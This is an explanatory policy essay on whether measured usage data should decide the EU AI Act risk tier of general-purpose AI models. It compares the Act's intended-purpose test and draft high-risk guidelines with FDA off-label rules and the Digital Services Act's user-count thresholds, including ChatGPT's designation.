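# Using real usage data to decide which risk tier a general-purpose AI model belongs in

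## What risk tiers are and what usage data could add

A risk tier is a legal category that carries a fixed set of obligations. Some legislators regulate artificial intelligence by sorting products into these tiers, so the maker of a spam filter has almost no obligations, while the maker of a tool for screening job applicants has many. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the most developed law of this type. It assigns most products to a tier based on their *intended purpose*, which is the use the maker describes in the product's instructions, marketing and technical documents.

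That suits a product with one job, but a general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind today's chatbots can draft a letter, debug a program and rank forty job applicants by merit, and their makers sell them for all of these uses. An alternative is to base the tier, wholly or partly, on records of what people do with a model once it is on the market. Its maker already keeps most of these records.

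### Models, systems, providers and deployers

A company might train a large language model and offer it to the public as a chatbot. Most people would use it for everyday writing and questions, but some employers might paste in a stack of CVs and ask which five applicants to interview. *Computer says you're hired fired promoted*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that clients commonly ask whether general workplace AI tools become high-risk when managers use them in decisions about hiring and firing.

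The company has trained a *model* and sells a *system*. To distinguish the two, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure that arranges them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system under *Recital 97* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's binding articles.

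The line between an AI model and an AI system is less firm than this suggests. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and its relatives, and many of them were vague about this boundary. Where the line is drawn can affect who is liable. In a Chinese case that they describe, a court convicted the developers of a chat application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than to the underlying model because it found that components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

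The act also divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Under *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, a *provider* develops a model or a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The chatbot company is therefore the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and it owes both sets of duties. The employer who ranks applicants is a deployer. A job-seeker who asks the same chatbot at home to improve a CV is neither a provider nor a deployer.

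A software firm could also pay to use the model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and build a dedicated applicant-screening product on it. The act calls such a firm a *downstream provider*. Its product is a separate system with its own intended purpose, even though the same model ranks the applicants in both cases.

### The tiers of the AI Act

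The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, added by the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to systems whose providers intend that output, and to any system for which the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including measures to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported. In this one part of the act, what users do can already affect whether a system is lawful.

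A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is through product safety law, if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery, or is itself such a product. The second is through the list of uses in *Annex III*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The duties of a provider in this tier include running a quality-management system, putting the product through a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the act's requirements) and monitoring how it performs in use. This monitoring is required because of the tier and plays no part in setting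 it.

How fine the distinctions are becomes clear from the examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance:

- A tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk, even where the recruiters remain free to override it.
- A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the category, because the candidate controls it and the employer does not.
- A tool that only schedules interviews falls inside the employment category but escapes the tier as a narrow procedural task.

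A general chatbot can do all of these in one afternoon, for different people.

The tier below high-risk carries transparency duties. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the act, gives chatbots as the standard example, since people may take them for human. It adds that synthetic text, images, audio and video generated by AI systems must be clearly marked. The invented chatbot belongs at least in this tier. The act leaves everything else unregulated as minimal risk.

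The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, and an extra tier applies to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a model belongs in that tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25, or ten trillion trillion, floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model in the tier by individual decision, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* lists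 the number of business and end users among the factors it should consider.

*GPAI models*, an online copy of the relevant articles, lists the resulting duties: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

A provider can calculate training compute before anyone uses the model, but compute is a poor guide to where the model will be used. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that a compute threshold may miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that society hardly relies on. More basically, the systemic-risk and high-risk classifications are separate, as the hiring example shows. If the company's model passes 10^25 operations, the company must test it for systemic risks, but this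 does not make the chatbot a high-risk hiring system. The software firm's screening product remains high-risk even if it runs on a small model.

Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council did so on 29 June. It is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July. Its main effect on the tiers was to delay the rules for the listed high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year, chiefly because the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late.

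| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, including the systemic-risk tier | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market) |
| Ban on AI-made non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
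| Listed high-risk uses, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties for AI systems that rank job applicants do not yet apply. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect mostly stay exempt until their design changes significantly, even if people start using them for different purposes.

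The European Union's amendment also settled that the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems built on them by the same company. Other deployers stay under national authorities. In the example, the AI Office supervises the company that holds the chatbot's records, while a national regulator supervises the employer who uses the chatbot to rank applicants.

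### What the records contain

The simplest usage data are *user counts*. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how providers could report them. Providers would count the registered users who send more than N requests to a particular model within a period T, such as a month, with the regulator choosing N and T. Where a service needs no registration, they would count internet addresses instead, which is noisier because one person may use several. People who use a model through an API customer's product are harder to count. The software firm in the example looks like a single user to the company that rents it the model, though hundreds of recruiters may work with its product. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the firm report its own users as well, and they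 accept a little double counting as a result.

They count only people who interact with a model directly, because counting everyone its output reaches would include practically everyone on the internet. That makes sense for their main worry, that a biased model could gradually shift the views of the millions who talk to it, but it works badly for hiring. When a recruiter uses a model to rank two hundred applicants, only the recruiter is counted.

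*Metadata* are what a provider knows about a request apart from its text: the time, the length, the model version, the account that sent it, that account's monthly volume, and often the customer's country and line of business. If the account belongs to a recruitment-software firm, that strongly suggests the model is being used for hiring. But if a haulage company ranks drivers' applications on the public chatbot, the metadata show at most that the user is a haulage company. Metadata are better for detecting use in a sensitive sector, such as healthcare or finance, than for identifying a task. Röttger and colleagues recognise that "reach" could also mean deployment in such settings, but leave this outside their study.

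The *content* of conversations is the only one of these records that can directly show an employer asking for a ranking. But the reader, human or machine, still has to work out who is asking, because a CV and a job description appear together both when a recruiter screens a candidate and when a candidate prepares an application. Content is also by far the most intrusive record. Röttger and colleagues don't use it, because they assume that nothing can be known about what users discuss with a model.

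An analyst with access to conversation content, or good enough metadata, can estimate a *use distribution*, which is the share of a model's activity that falls into each kind of use. If a model handles n conversations in a month and n_k of them belong to use k, the share of that use is p_k = n_k / n. The shares add up to one when each conversation gets exactly one label.

The share of use that involves ranking job applicants depends on whether an analyst measures a single system or the model underneath it. Suppose the public chatbot handles 10 million conversations in a month, and employers rank applicants in 5,000 of them, or 0.05%. Suppose also that the software firm's screening product handles 20,000 conversations, of which 18,000, or 90%, are rankings. For the model underneath both, the share is 23,000 out of 10.02 million, or about 0.23%. Although the chatbot's share is small, each of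 its 5,000 ranking conversations may have decided who got an interview. Counting users instead of conversations would change the shares again, because one recruiter can account for hundreds of conversations.

### How much force a measurement could have

A legislator who wanted to use such figures would have to decide how much legal force to give them. There are broadly three strengths.

In the strongest version, measured use replaces stated purpose. The law would set a threshold, such as a certain number or share of conversations in which employers rank applicants, and a system that crossed it would be high-risk whatever purpose its provider had stated. A clause in the chatbot's terms forbidding its use in hiring would affect the tier only if it changed what users did. Measurement errors would directly cause duties to be wrongly imposed or lifted.

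In a middle version, measured use creates a presumption that the provider can rebut, much as 10^25 training operations does now under the act. Once the figures passed the threshold, the chatbot would count as high-risk unless the company showed otherwise. It might show that the analysis had mistaken job-seekers polishing their CVs for employers screening them. The provider would have to correct any error, and it also has the best access to the data.

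In the weakest version, measured use only triggers a review. If the figures were above the line, an authority would have to review the chatbot and decide whether to change its tier based on all the evidence, including its stated purpose. The nearest existing parallel is the Commission's power to designate models individually, which it can use after a formal alert from the act's scientific panel. A false alarm would take up staff time at the authority and involve the company in some correspondence. A use that the figures missed would not be reviewed unless someone reported it another way.

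## How stated purpose sets the tier today

The AI Act already contains a test that measured use would have to replace or supplement. The provider applies this test itself, before the system reaches the market, based on what it has written about its own product.

The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably use them as a starting point when they begin enforcing the rules for listed high-risk uses in December 2027.

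### From intended purpose to tier

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including "the specific context and conditions of use". To classify the system, the provider compares this purpose with the uses listed in Annex III. If the purpose includes a listed use, the system is high-risk under Article 6 unless an exemption applies.

For the listed uses, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". A system that ranks job applicants stays in the high-risk tier even if a recruiter checks every ranking, because human oversight is one of the duties within that tier. The number of users doesn't matter either, because the provider must classify the system before releasing it. A ranking tool that nobody buys is still high-risk. A new product therefore has no usage records when its provider must classify it. A provider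 replacing an older version does have records, but has no reason under this test to consult them.

The exemption in Article 6(3) covers listed systems that only do minor work around a decision: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, spotting patterns in past decisions, or preparing material for an assessment. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, documents that judgement, and registers the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to get round the rules. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, so a tool that ranks forty CVs by merit would not qualify.

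The applicant-screening product from the earlier example is therefore high-risk, because its brochure says it ranks candidates. The public chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose its maker advertises it as an assistant for work and everyday life and never mentions hiring, but employers use it to rank applicants in 5,000 conversations a month. On a narrow reading of Article 3(12), the company has not specified hiring as a use, so the chatbot is not high-risk.

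Those 5,000 conversations would then probably count as *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which Article 3(13) defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour that one could reasonably expect. The term can apply even if the employers are doing nothing wrong. As the Commission points out in the draft, such use is by definition outside the intended purpose, so it cannot make a system high-risk. It matters mainly for systems already in the high-risk tier, whose providers must consider foreseeable misuse when they assess risks under Article 9. The maker of the screening product might have to consider that managers will also use it to choose whom to make redundant. The chatbot's maker has no such duty, although its product may affect more people.

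Even a predictable use of a chatbot can make it high-risk only if the provider's description includes that use.

### When a user changes the purpose

If the chatbot is not high-risk, an employer who ranks applicants with it may still take on the duties of a provider. Article 25(1)(c) assigns those duties to anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, and it expressly includes general-purpose systems. A haulage company that pastes drivers' applications into a chatbot it subscribes to and asks for a ranking could therefore go from deployer to provider of a high-risk hiring system. It would then have to run a quality-management system and a conformity assessment.

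The act defines intended purpose as the provider's intention, so it is not obvious how a user could modify it. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm commentary, treats the user of a multi-purpose tool as the one who defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's draft, which equates intended use with the purpose the provider has defined. "Modify" could also mean something more lasting than a single prompt, such as an instruction to all managers or a saved template. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, it is unclear whether one afternoon of ranking is enough to modify the intended purpose.

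Once the purpose has changed, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment of July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

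Excluding hiring can therefore benefit the chatbot's maker twice, by keeping the chatbot out of the tier and by sparing the maker from assisting the haulage company. The haulage company would then be responsible for documenting a model that it cannot inspect. If it knew this, it would presumably stop using the chatbot to rank drivers, which may be what the legislators wanted. But it may well not know, and this test does not require the chatbot's maker to check its own logs, where it could notice the use.

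### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Most providers of general chatbots would exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service if that were enough to avoid the tier. Some were already doing so in their acceptable-use policies by January 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (2025). In paragraph 12 of the draft, the Commission tries to limit the effect of such clauses.

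Under the paragraph on systems with multiple purposes, including general-purpose ones, an authority would read the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation together. If these describe a product that is "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", without ruling out high-risk uses or consistently restricting the product, its intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. The European Commission adds that this holds particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning effectively promote it. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

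DLA Piper reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut, because many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

Paragraph 12 also affects who must carry out the duties when the haulage company ranks its drivers, because Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk.

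| What the chatbot company's materials contain | Tier of the chatbot | Who has the provider's duties for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Broad marketing and no exclusions | High-risk | The chatbot company |
| Recruitment examples in the marketing, and an exclusion only in the terms of service | High-risk | The chatbot company |
| A clear exclusion of hiring, and of the other listed uses, in every document | Not high-risk | Probably the haulage company |

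The number of employers who rank applicants doesn't affect any of these rows. In the earlier example, rankings were 0.05% of the chatbot's conversations, but broad marketing would still put the whole chatbot in the tier. Under the draft's wording, a consistent exclusion would keep it out even if rankings were half of its conversations.

Paragraph 12 may still change, because the Commission had not published a final version of the high-risk guidelines as of 5 December 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. On 30 July, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the Commission had adopted its final guidelines on the act's transparency duties, but that the high-risk guidelines were still a draft. In September, European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) gave the end of the year as the date for adopting them.

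### The dispute over general-purpose systems

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which lobbies for business-software companies, objected during the consultation that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 of the draft guidelines together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category" (*Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, 2026). The Commission tells providers in paragraph 11 to leave no ambiguity about the uses they intend. In paragraph 90, it denies the Article 6(3) exemption to components of a larger system that materially influences decisions about individuals. Such systems include agentic ones, in which AI programs carry out chains of linked actions.

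The BSA wants the Commission to consider contractual limits and give examples of sufficient ones. It would keep a system outside the high-risk tier if the provider presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for a high-risk use. Anyone who then puts the system to such a use would take on the duties under Article 25(1)(c), because the provider may be unable to effectively control, or even see, what customers do with it.

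The large model providers make a similar argument. Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, responds in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that they misrepresent Paragraph 12. The paragraph classifies systems as high-risk if their providers present them as able to do anything and set no genuine limits. It does not cover every capable model, and a provider can avoid the classification by setting genuine limits. Dantas adds that providers clearly know how to do this, since they already train their models to refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

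Dantas has the stronger argument on whether the category disappears, though the straw-man charge overstates how much stronger. The act defines a general-purpose system by its ability to serve a variety of purposes, and nothing in that definition keeps such a system out of the high-risk tier. The European Commission also confirms, in a footnote about software for assessing tenders, that a theoretical ability to assess a self-employed bidder does not make a system high-risk.

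The BSA could rely more on the wording of Article 25(1)(c). It refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until somebody changes their purpose, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. If paragraph 12 made almost all of them high-risk from the start, that part of the article would rarely apply. How many would remain outside the tier depends on what "consistently" means, and paragraph 12 gives no example of an exclusion that would qualify. The request for examples therefore seems reasonable, whatever one thinks of the rest.

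The BSA's own rule would go too far in the other direction. Hardly any general chatbot is specifically designed to rank job applicants, so a provider could truthfully say that its chatbot isn't, sell it to personnel departments and leave each of them to become a provider in its own right. A large employer might cope with that, but a haulage company with thirty drivers would not.

The claim about visibility is partly true, since providers cannot read much of their business and API traffic. But it is a weak objection to paragraph 12, because a company can comply without knowing what its customers type, as long as it knows what its own brochures and contracts contain. The objection would be far more serious for a tier based on measured use, because the provider would have to produce the usage figures.

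Dantas's comparison with bomb-making also has problems, because instructions for a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, while a CV and a job description may come from a recruiter, an applicant, or a teacher running a careers class. The Commission says the tier does not cover tools that help applicants. A chatbot that refused all such requests would turn away many people the act is not meant to stop, and one that asked users who they were could not check their answers. Narrower limits, such as refusing to rank several named people for the same job, look more practical, although an employer could get round that one by asking for a separate score for each applicant. Dantas accepts that providers could fairly argue that the rules make their models less useful, and would rather they did so openly.

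It is also doubtful that paragraph 12 requires a technical barrier. Dantas reads it as requiring a real exclusion, but its last sentence concerns how the provider *describes* the limits. Suppose the chatbot company deletes every recruitment example from its website and repeats in each document that the chatbot is not for assessing job applicants. It would seem to have complied, even if the chatbot still ranked applicants for anyone who pasted in their details. An authority might object that limits the product does not enforce are not coherent, and the draft does not settle the point.

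### Who writes the evidence

The provider writes almost everything that counts as evidence in this test. Article 3(12) lists the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Paragraph 12 adds its terms of service, usage policy and contracts, though a large customer may negotiate a contract. Neither list includes usage logs, surveys of deployers or complaints from rejected applicants. In a recital on safety components in the 2026 amendment, the European Union again left the provider to determine the intended purpose.

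This explains why the Commission puts so much weight on consistency. An authority can compare a provider's documents and catch a company that forbids use in hiring in its terms of service while advertising the chatbot to recruiters. It cannot catch a company this way if the documents all agree but don't reflect how customers use the chatbot.

In paragraph 12, only the phrase about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses goes beyond the documents. Although it refers to what the system can do, usage records could be relevant to it. A company whose own analysis had found 5,000 rankings a month could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen them. But the draft does not require such an analysis, and a company that had never done one could more easily plead ignorance.

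In places, the draft also comes close to judging a system by its effects. In the footnote about tenders, the Commission says the software stays out of the tier only if its use does not in fact select or exclude the self-employed person behind a bid. One of its hiring examples is a background-checking tool whose risk scores, in practice, heavily influence which candidates advance, even though a person formally reviews each file. DLA Piper concludes that authorities may have to assess a tool's influence on hiring decisions based on how employers actually deploy it. If so, facts about use are already starting to affect a test that officially excludes them.

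### Where actual use already counts

Elsewhere, the European Union's AI Act explicitly takes actual use into account. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within one of its eight areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already on it. The criteria for judging that risk include how much people have used such a system, or are likely to, and how much harm its use has already caused. The same criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list.

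Under Article 7, usage data can help to decide which purposes are dangerous, but not which systems have those purposes. Suppose the data showed that thousands of landlords were asking chatbots to choose between prospective tenants, a use the list does not mention. The Commission might regard private renting as an essential service and cite the figures as a reason to add tenant selection. The addition alone would not make any particular chatbot high-risk, because each provider would compare its own stated purpose with the longer list. If a provider had excluded tenant selection in all its documents, its chatbot would stay in the same tier.

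Article 112 requires the Commission to review the high-risk list every year, which gives it a regular chance to consider usage data. So far it has mostly asked for opinions. The consultation on the draft guidelines also collected input for the annual review, through an online form with character limits, and anyone with usage figures could have submitted them. Usage analytics from the largest providers would be an obvious addition and would not require changing how the act classifies systems.

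Post-market monitoring, required by Article 72, is the closest the act comes to routinely measuring use. Article 3 defines it as the activities by which providers "collect and review experience gained from the use" of their systems to find out whether anything needs correcting. The duty applies only to high-risk systems. The screening firm must gather data on how its product performs for recruiters, but the chatbot company, if its product is outside that tier, need not find out whether recruiters use it at all. The act therefore does not require monitoring where it might reveal that a system belongs in a higher tier.

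The European Union's ban on AI-made intimate images shows that legislators can draft the rule differently. It can cover a provider who never intended such images but lacks adequate safeguards, including ways to correct known misuse. This applies only if users can produce the images without significant technical modification, and a deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for that purpose. A similar rule for hiring could place a provider in the tier, whatever its documents contained, if it knew that its model was widely used to rank applicants and did nothing about it. But legislators would need to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard for a task that, unlike making such images, is legal.

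### Off-label use in American drug and device law

American regulators have dealt for decades with products that people use for purposes other than the stated one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a drug or medical device for particular uses, but doctors may lawfully prescribe or use it for others, which is called off-label use. Manufacturers often know about this. If their knowledge alone proved that they intended the new use, a company could break the law just because doctors used its product in a new way.

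The FDA addressed this in an August 2021 rule on intended uses, with parallel wording for drugs and devices. The rule defines intended use by the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". Labels, advertisements and statements can show that intent, as in the EU, but so can the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A company's knowledge that people use the product for an unlabelled purpose may be part of the evidence. However, the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using the product in that way. The agency also deleted an older sentence requiring a manufacturer that knew of another use to supply labelling for it.

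The FDA's rule is a precedent for treating AI usage data as evidence that can't settle the tier alone. Under a similar rule, 5,000 rankings a month would not by themselves make the chatbot a hiring system. But if the company saw the figures and then added a button for comparing candidates, or sent sales staff to a recruitment fair, an authority could infer from these facts together that hiring had become one of the chatbot's purposes. The EU's test, on its face, does not allow that inference. Even so, such a rule would fall well short of setting the tier automatically from usage numbers. The FDA's rule contains no threshold, so it doesn't help decide how many rankings should prompt an authority to look into a product.

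The American rule is too narrow to show that a provider's knowledge should never be enough. The FDA's protection covers products that the agency has already authorised for some use or exempted from prior review, and it concerns use by health care providers, who need a licence and are answerable for their patients. No authority has assessed the chatbot for any purpose, and the manager at the haulage company needs no licence to rank drivers with it.

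## Laws that already set obligations by number of users

The FDA's rule has no threshold, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, does. The DSA regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. A service qualifies for its strictest tier once 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it in an average month. This is the simplest existing way to set a tier by measured use, because the European Commission needs to know only how many people use a service, not what they use it for.

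### From a published count to a designation

Online platforms and search engines must publish their number of *active recipients* in the EU every six months. This is the average number of people who used the service each month over the preceding half-year. A person counts as active on a marketplace just by seeing another seller's content, according to a case summary in the legal journal eucrim. On a search engine, a person has to submit a query and see the results.

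If the number reaches 45 million, the Commission can designate the service as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. The Commission usually relies on the company's own figure. According to the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that its store had passed the threshold, and the Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later. The Commission may also request more information from the company or use "any other information available", so a company cannot avoid designation just by publishing a low figure.

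A designated service has four months to comply with extra duties. It must assess and reduce the *systemic risks* that its design creates, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, fundamental rights and elections. Independent auditors check its work, and approved researchers can request its data. It also pays an annual fee towards the cost of supervision. These fees totalled €54.8 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A service can also leave the tier, as the pornography site Stripchat did in 2025. There are 28 designated services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

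### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which made it the first AI chatbot in that tier. The decision was based on OpenAI's average of 159.1 million users for the six months to March 2026, which counts only people who used ChatGPT's search function.

OpenAI counted only search because the DSA has no category for chatbots. The DSA's top tier covers platforms, which publish content supplied by their users, and search engines, which let people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT fits the second definition when it looks something up on the web, but not when it drafts a letter from what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page therefore gives a figure for "our online search features" and none for ChatGPT as a whole. If the haulage company's manager pastes drivers' applications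 into ChatGPT and asks for a ranking, that figure includes the manager only if ChatGPT also searches the web for them during the month.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue for a broader reading because a model trained on much of the internet meets the same need as a search engine, even when it answers without searching the web. This is hard to reconcile with the DSA's wording, which refers to searching websites and defines a search engine's active recipients as people who see indexed information. They argue more convincingly that custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular tasks, resemble user-supplied content on a platform and could give ChatGPT a second way to qualify for the tier. However, the number of people who use custom GPTs is not public.

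The search count had passed the threshold long before the designation. Search Engine Land reported a rise from 11.2 million in one six-month period to 41.3 million in the next, which ended in March 2025. It then grew as follows:

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
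| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Commission designated ChatGPT eleven months after the end of the first period in which its user count exceeded the threshold. The delay seems to have been about the legal category, since the count was always well above the threshold. In April 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) described the Commission as still making its assessment, although the latest figure was far above 45 million. Even when a law sets obligations only by number of users, regulators must first decide what kind of service those users are using, which can take longer than counting them if the product has many functions.

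### What the designation means for the chat function

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's user base, and that most people experience it mainly as a chat. They think the Commission's decision does not separate search from chat. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. The comparison is awkward because it suggests that one part of a product can be in the tier while another stays outside.

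Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. Even if it doesn't, OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks, because Article 34(1) covers risks from a designated service and its "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. Even if it is not one, they expect the risk assessment to examine the underlying model more broadly, from its training data to the way it ranks and cites sources.

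The Commission has already used the DSA against a chatbot that it never designated. In January 2026 it opened proceedings against the social network X over its deployment of Grok, its built-in chatbot, citing risks such as manipulated sexually explicit images. X was in the tier because of its own users, so the Commission did not need to count Grok's. This approach would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, because the designated function, search, is a feature of the chatbot rather than the service that contains it. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so search would be the smaller part of the product. Treating the rest of ChatGPT as a system "related" to search would be a stretch, though perhaps not impossible.

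The companies have four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet their new duties under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Press reports give different dates for OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November 2026, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December. By the Commission's deadline, the extra duties do not yet apply to ChatGPT as of early December 2026. The DSA's ordinary rules for search engines do apply, and both OpenAI and the Commission have accepted this since 2024.

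### Zalando and the burden of proof

The exact counting method hardly mattered for ChatGPT, whose search count was more than three times the threshold, but it can matter a great deal for services closer to the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day, had reported about 48 million users. An overcount of 7% would have been enough to put it in the tier by mistake.

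The DSA allows the Commission to set a common counting method, but companies have so far mostly devised their own. Just after losing the first court case about a designation, the German fashion retailer Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method makes the law's application "incoherent, uneven".

Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its Partner Programme. It is an online platform under the DSA only because of the Partner Programme, where it publishes information from others. The Commission nevertheless counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month. Zalando estimated the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the value of the programme's sales.

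The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the designation on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the count should include everyone exposed to the partners' information, whether or not they bought anything. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, its page looked the same whoever the seller was, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size or other specification. Because Zalando could not tell which users had been exposed, the court allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million as exposed.

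In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the company. That is defensible, since only Zalando could have kept the necessary records. Its sales figures were also a poor substitute, because they leave out people who viewed a partner's products without buying anything. But the 83 million is then only an upper limit on the number of exposed users, and the court did not need to find out whether the real number was above 45 million.

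Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025. Its six grounds include claims that the court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* lists the case as still under appeal.

If the ruling stands, it could affect AI products with several functions. OpenAI publishes the number of its search users, so it can evidently tell them apart from its other users. If a chatbot company could not do this, the Commission might count all its users, which gives such companies a reason to keep better records.

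### Meta, TikTok and the choice of data

Meta and TikTok went to court over the supervisory fee, which depends partly on each service's number of active recipients. For the 2023 fees, the Commission used data from two market-research firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, instead of the companies' own counts, because the companies had used different methods and sources and some had claimed confidentiality. It applied one method to every service and attached a description of it to each fee decision.

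TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures companies reported, and asked for more information where those figures seemed wrong. The EU General Court rejected this argument in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). The rules list reported figures, requested information and other available information as alternatives, without ranking them. The Commission also had good reason to measure every service the same way, because the fee depends on how large each service is relative to the others.

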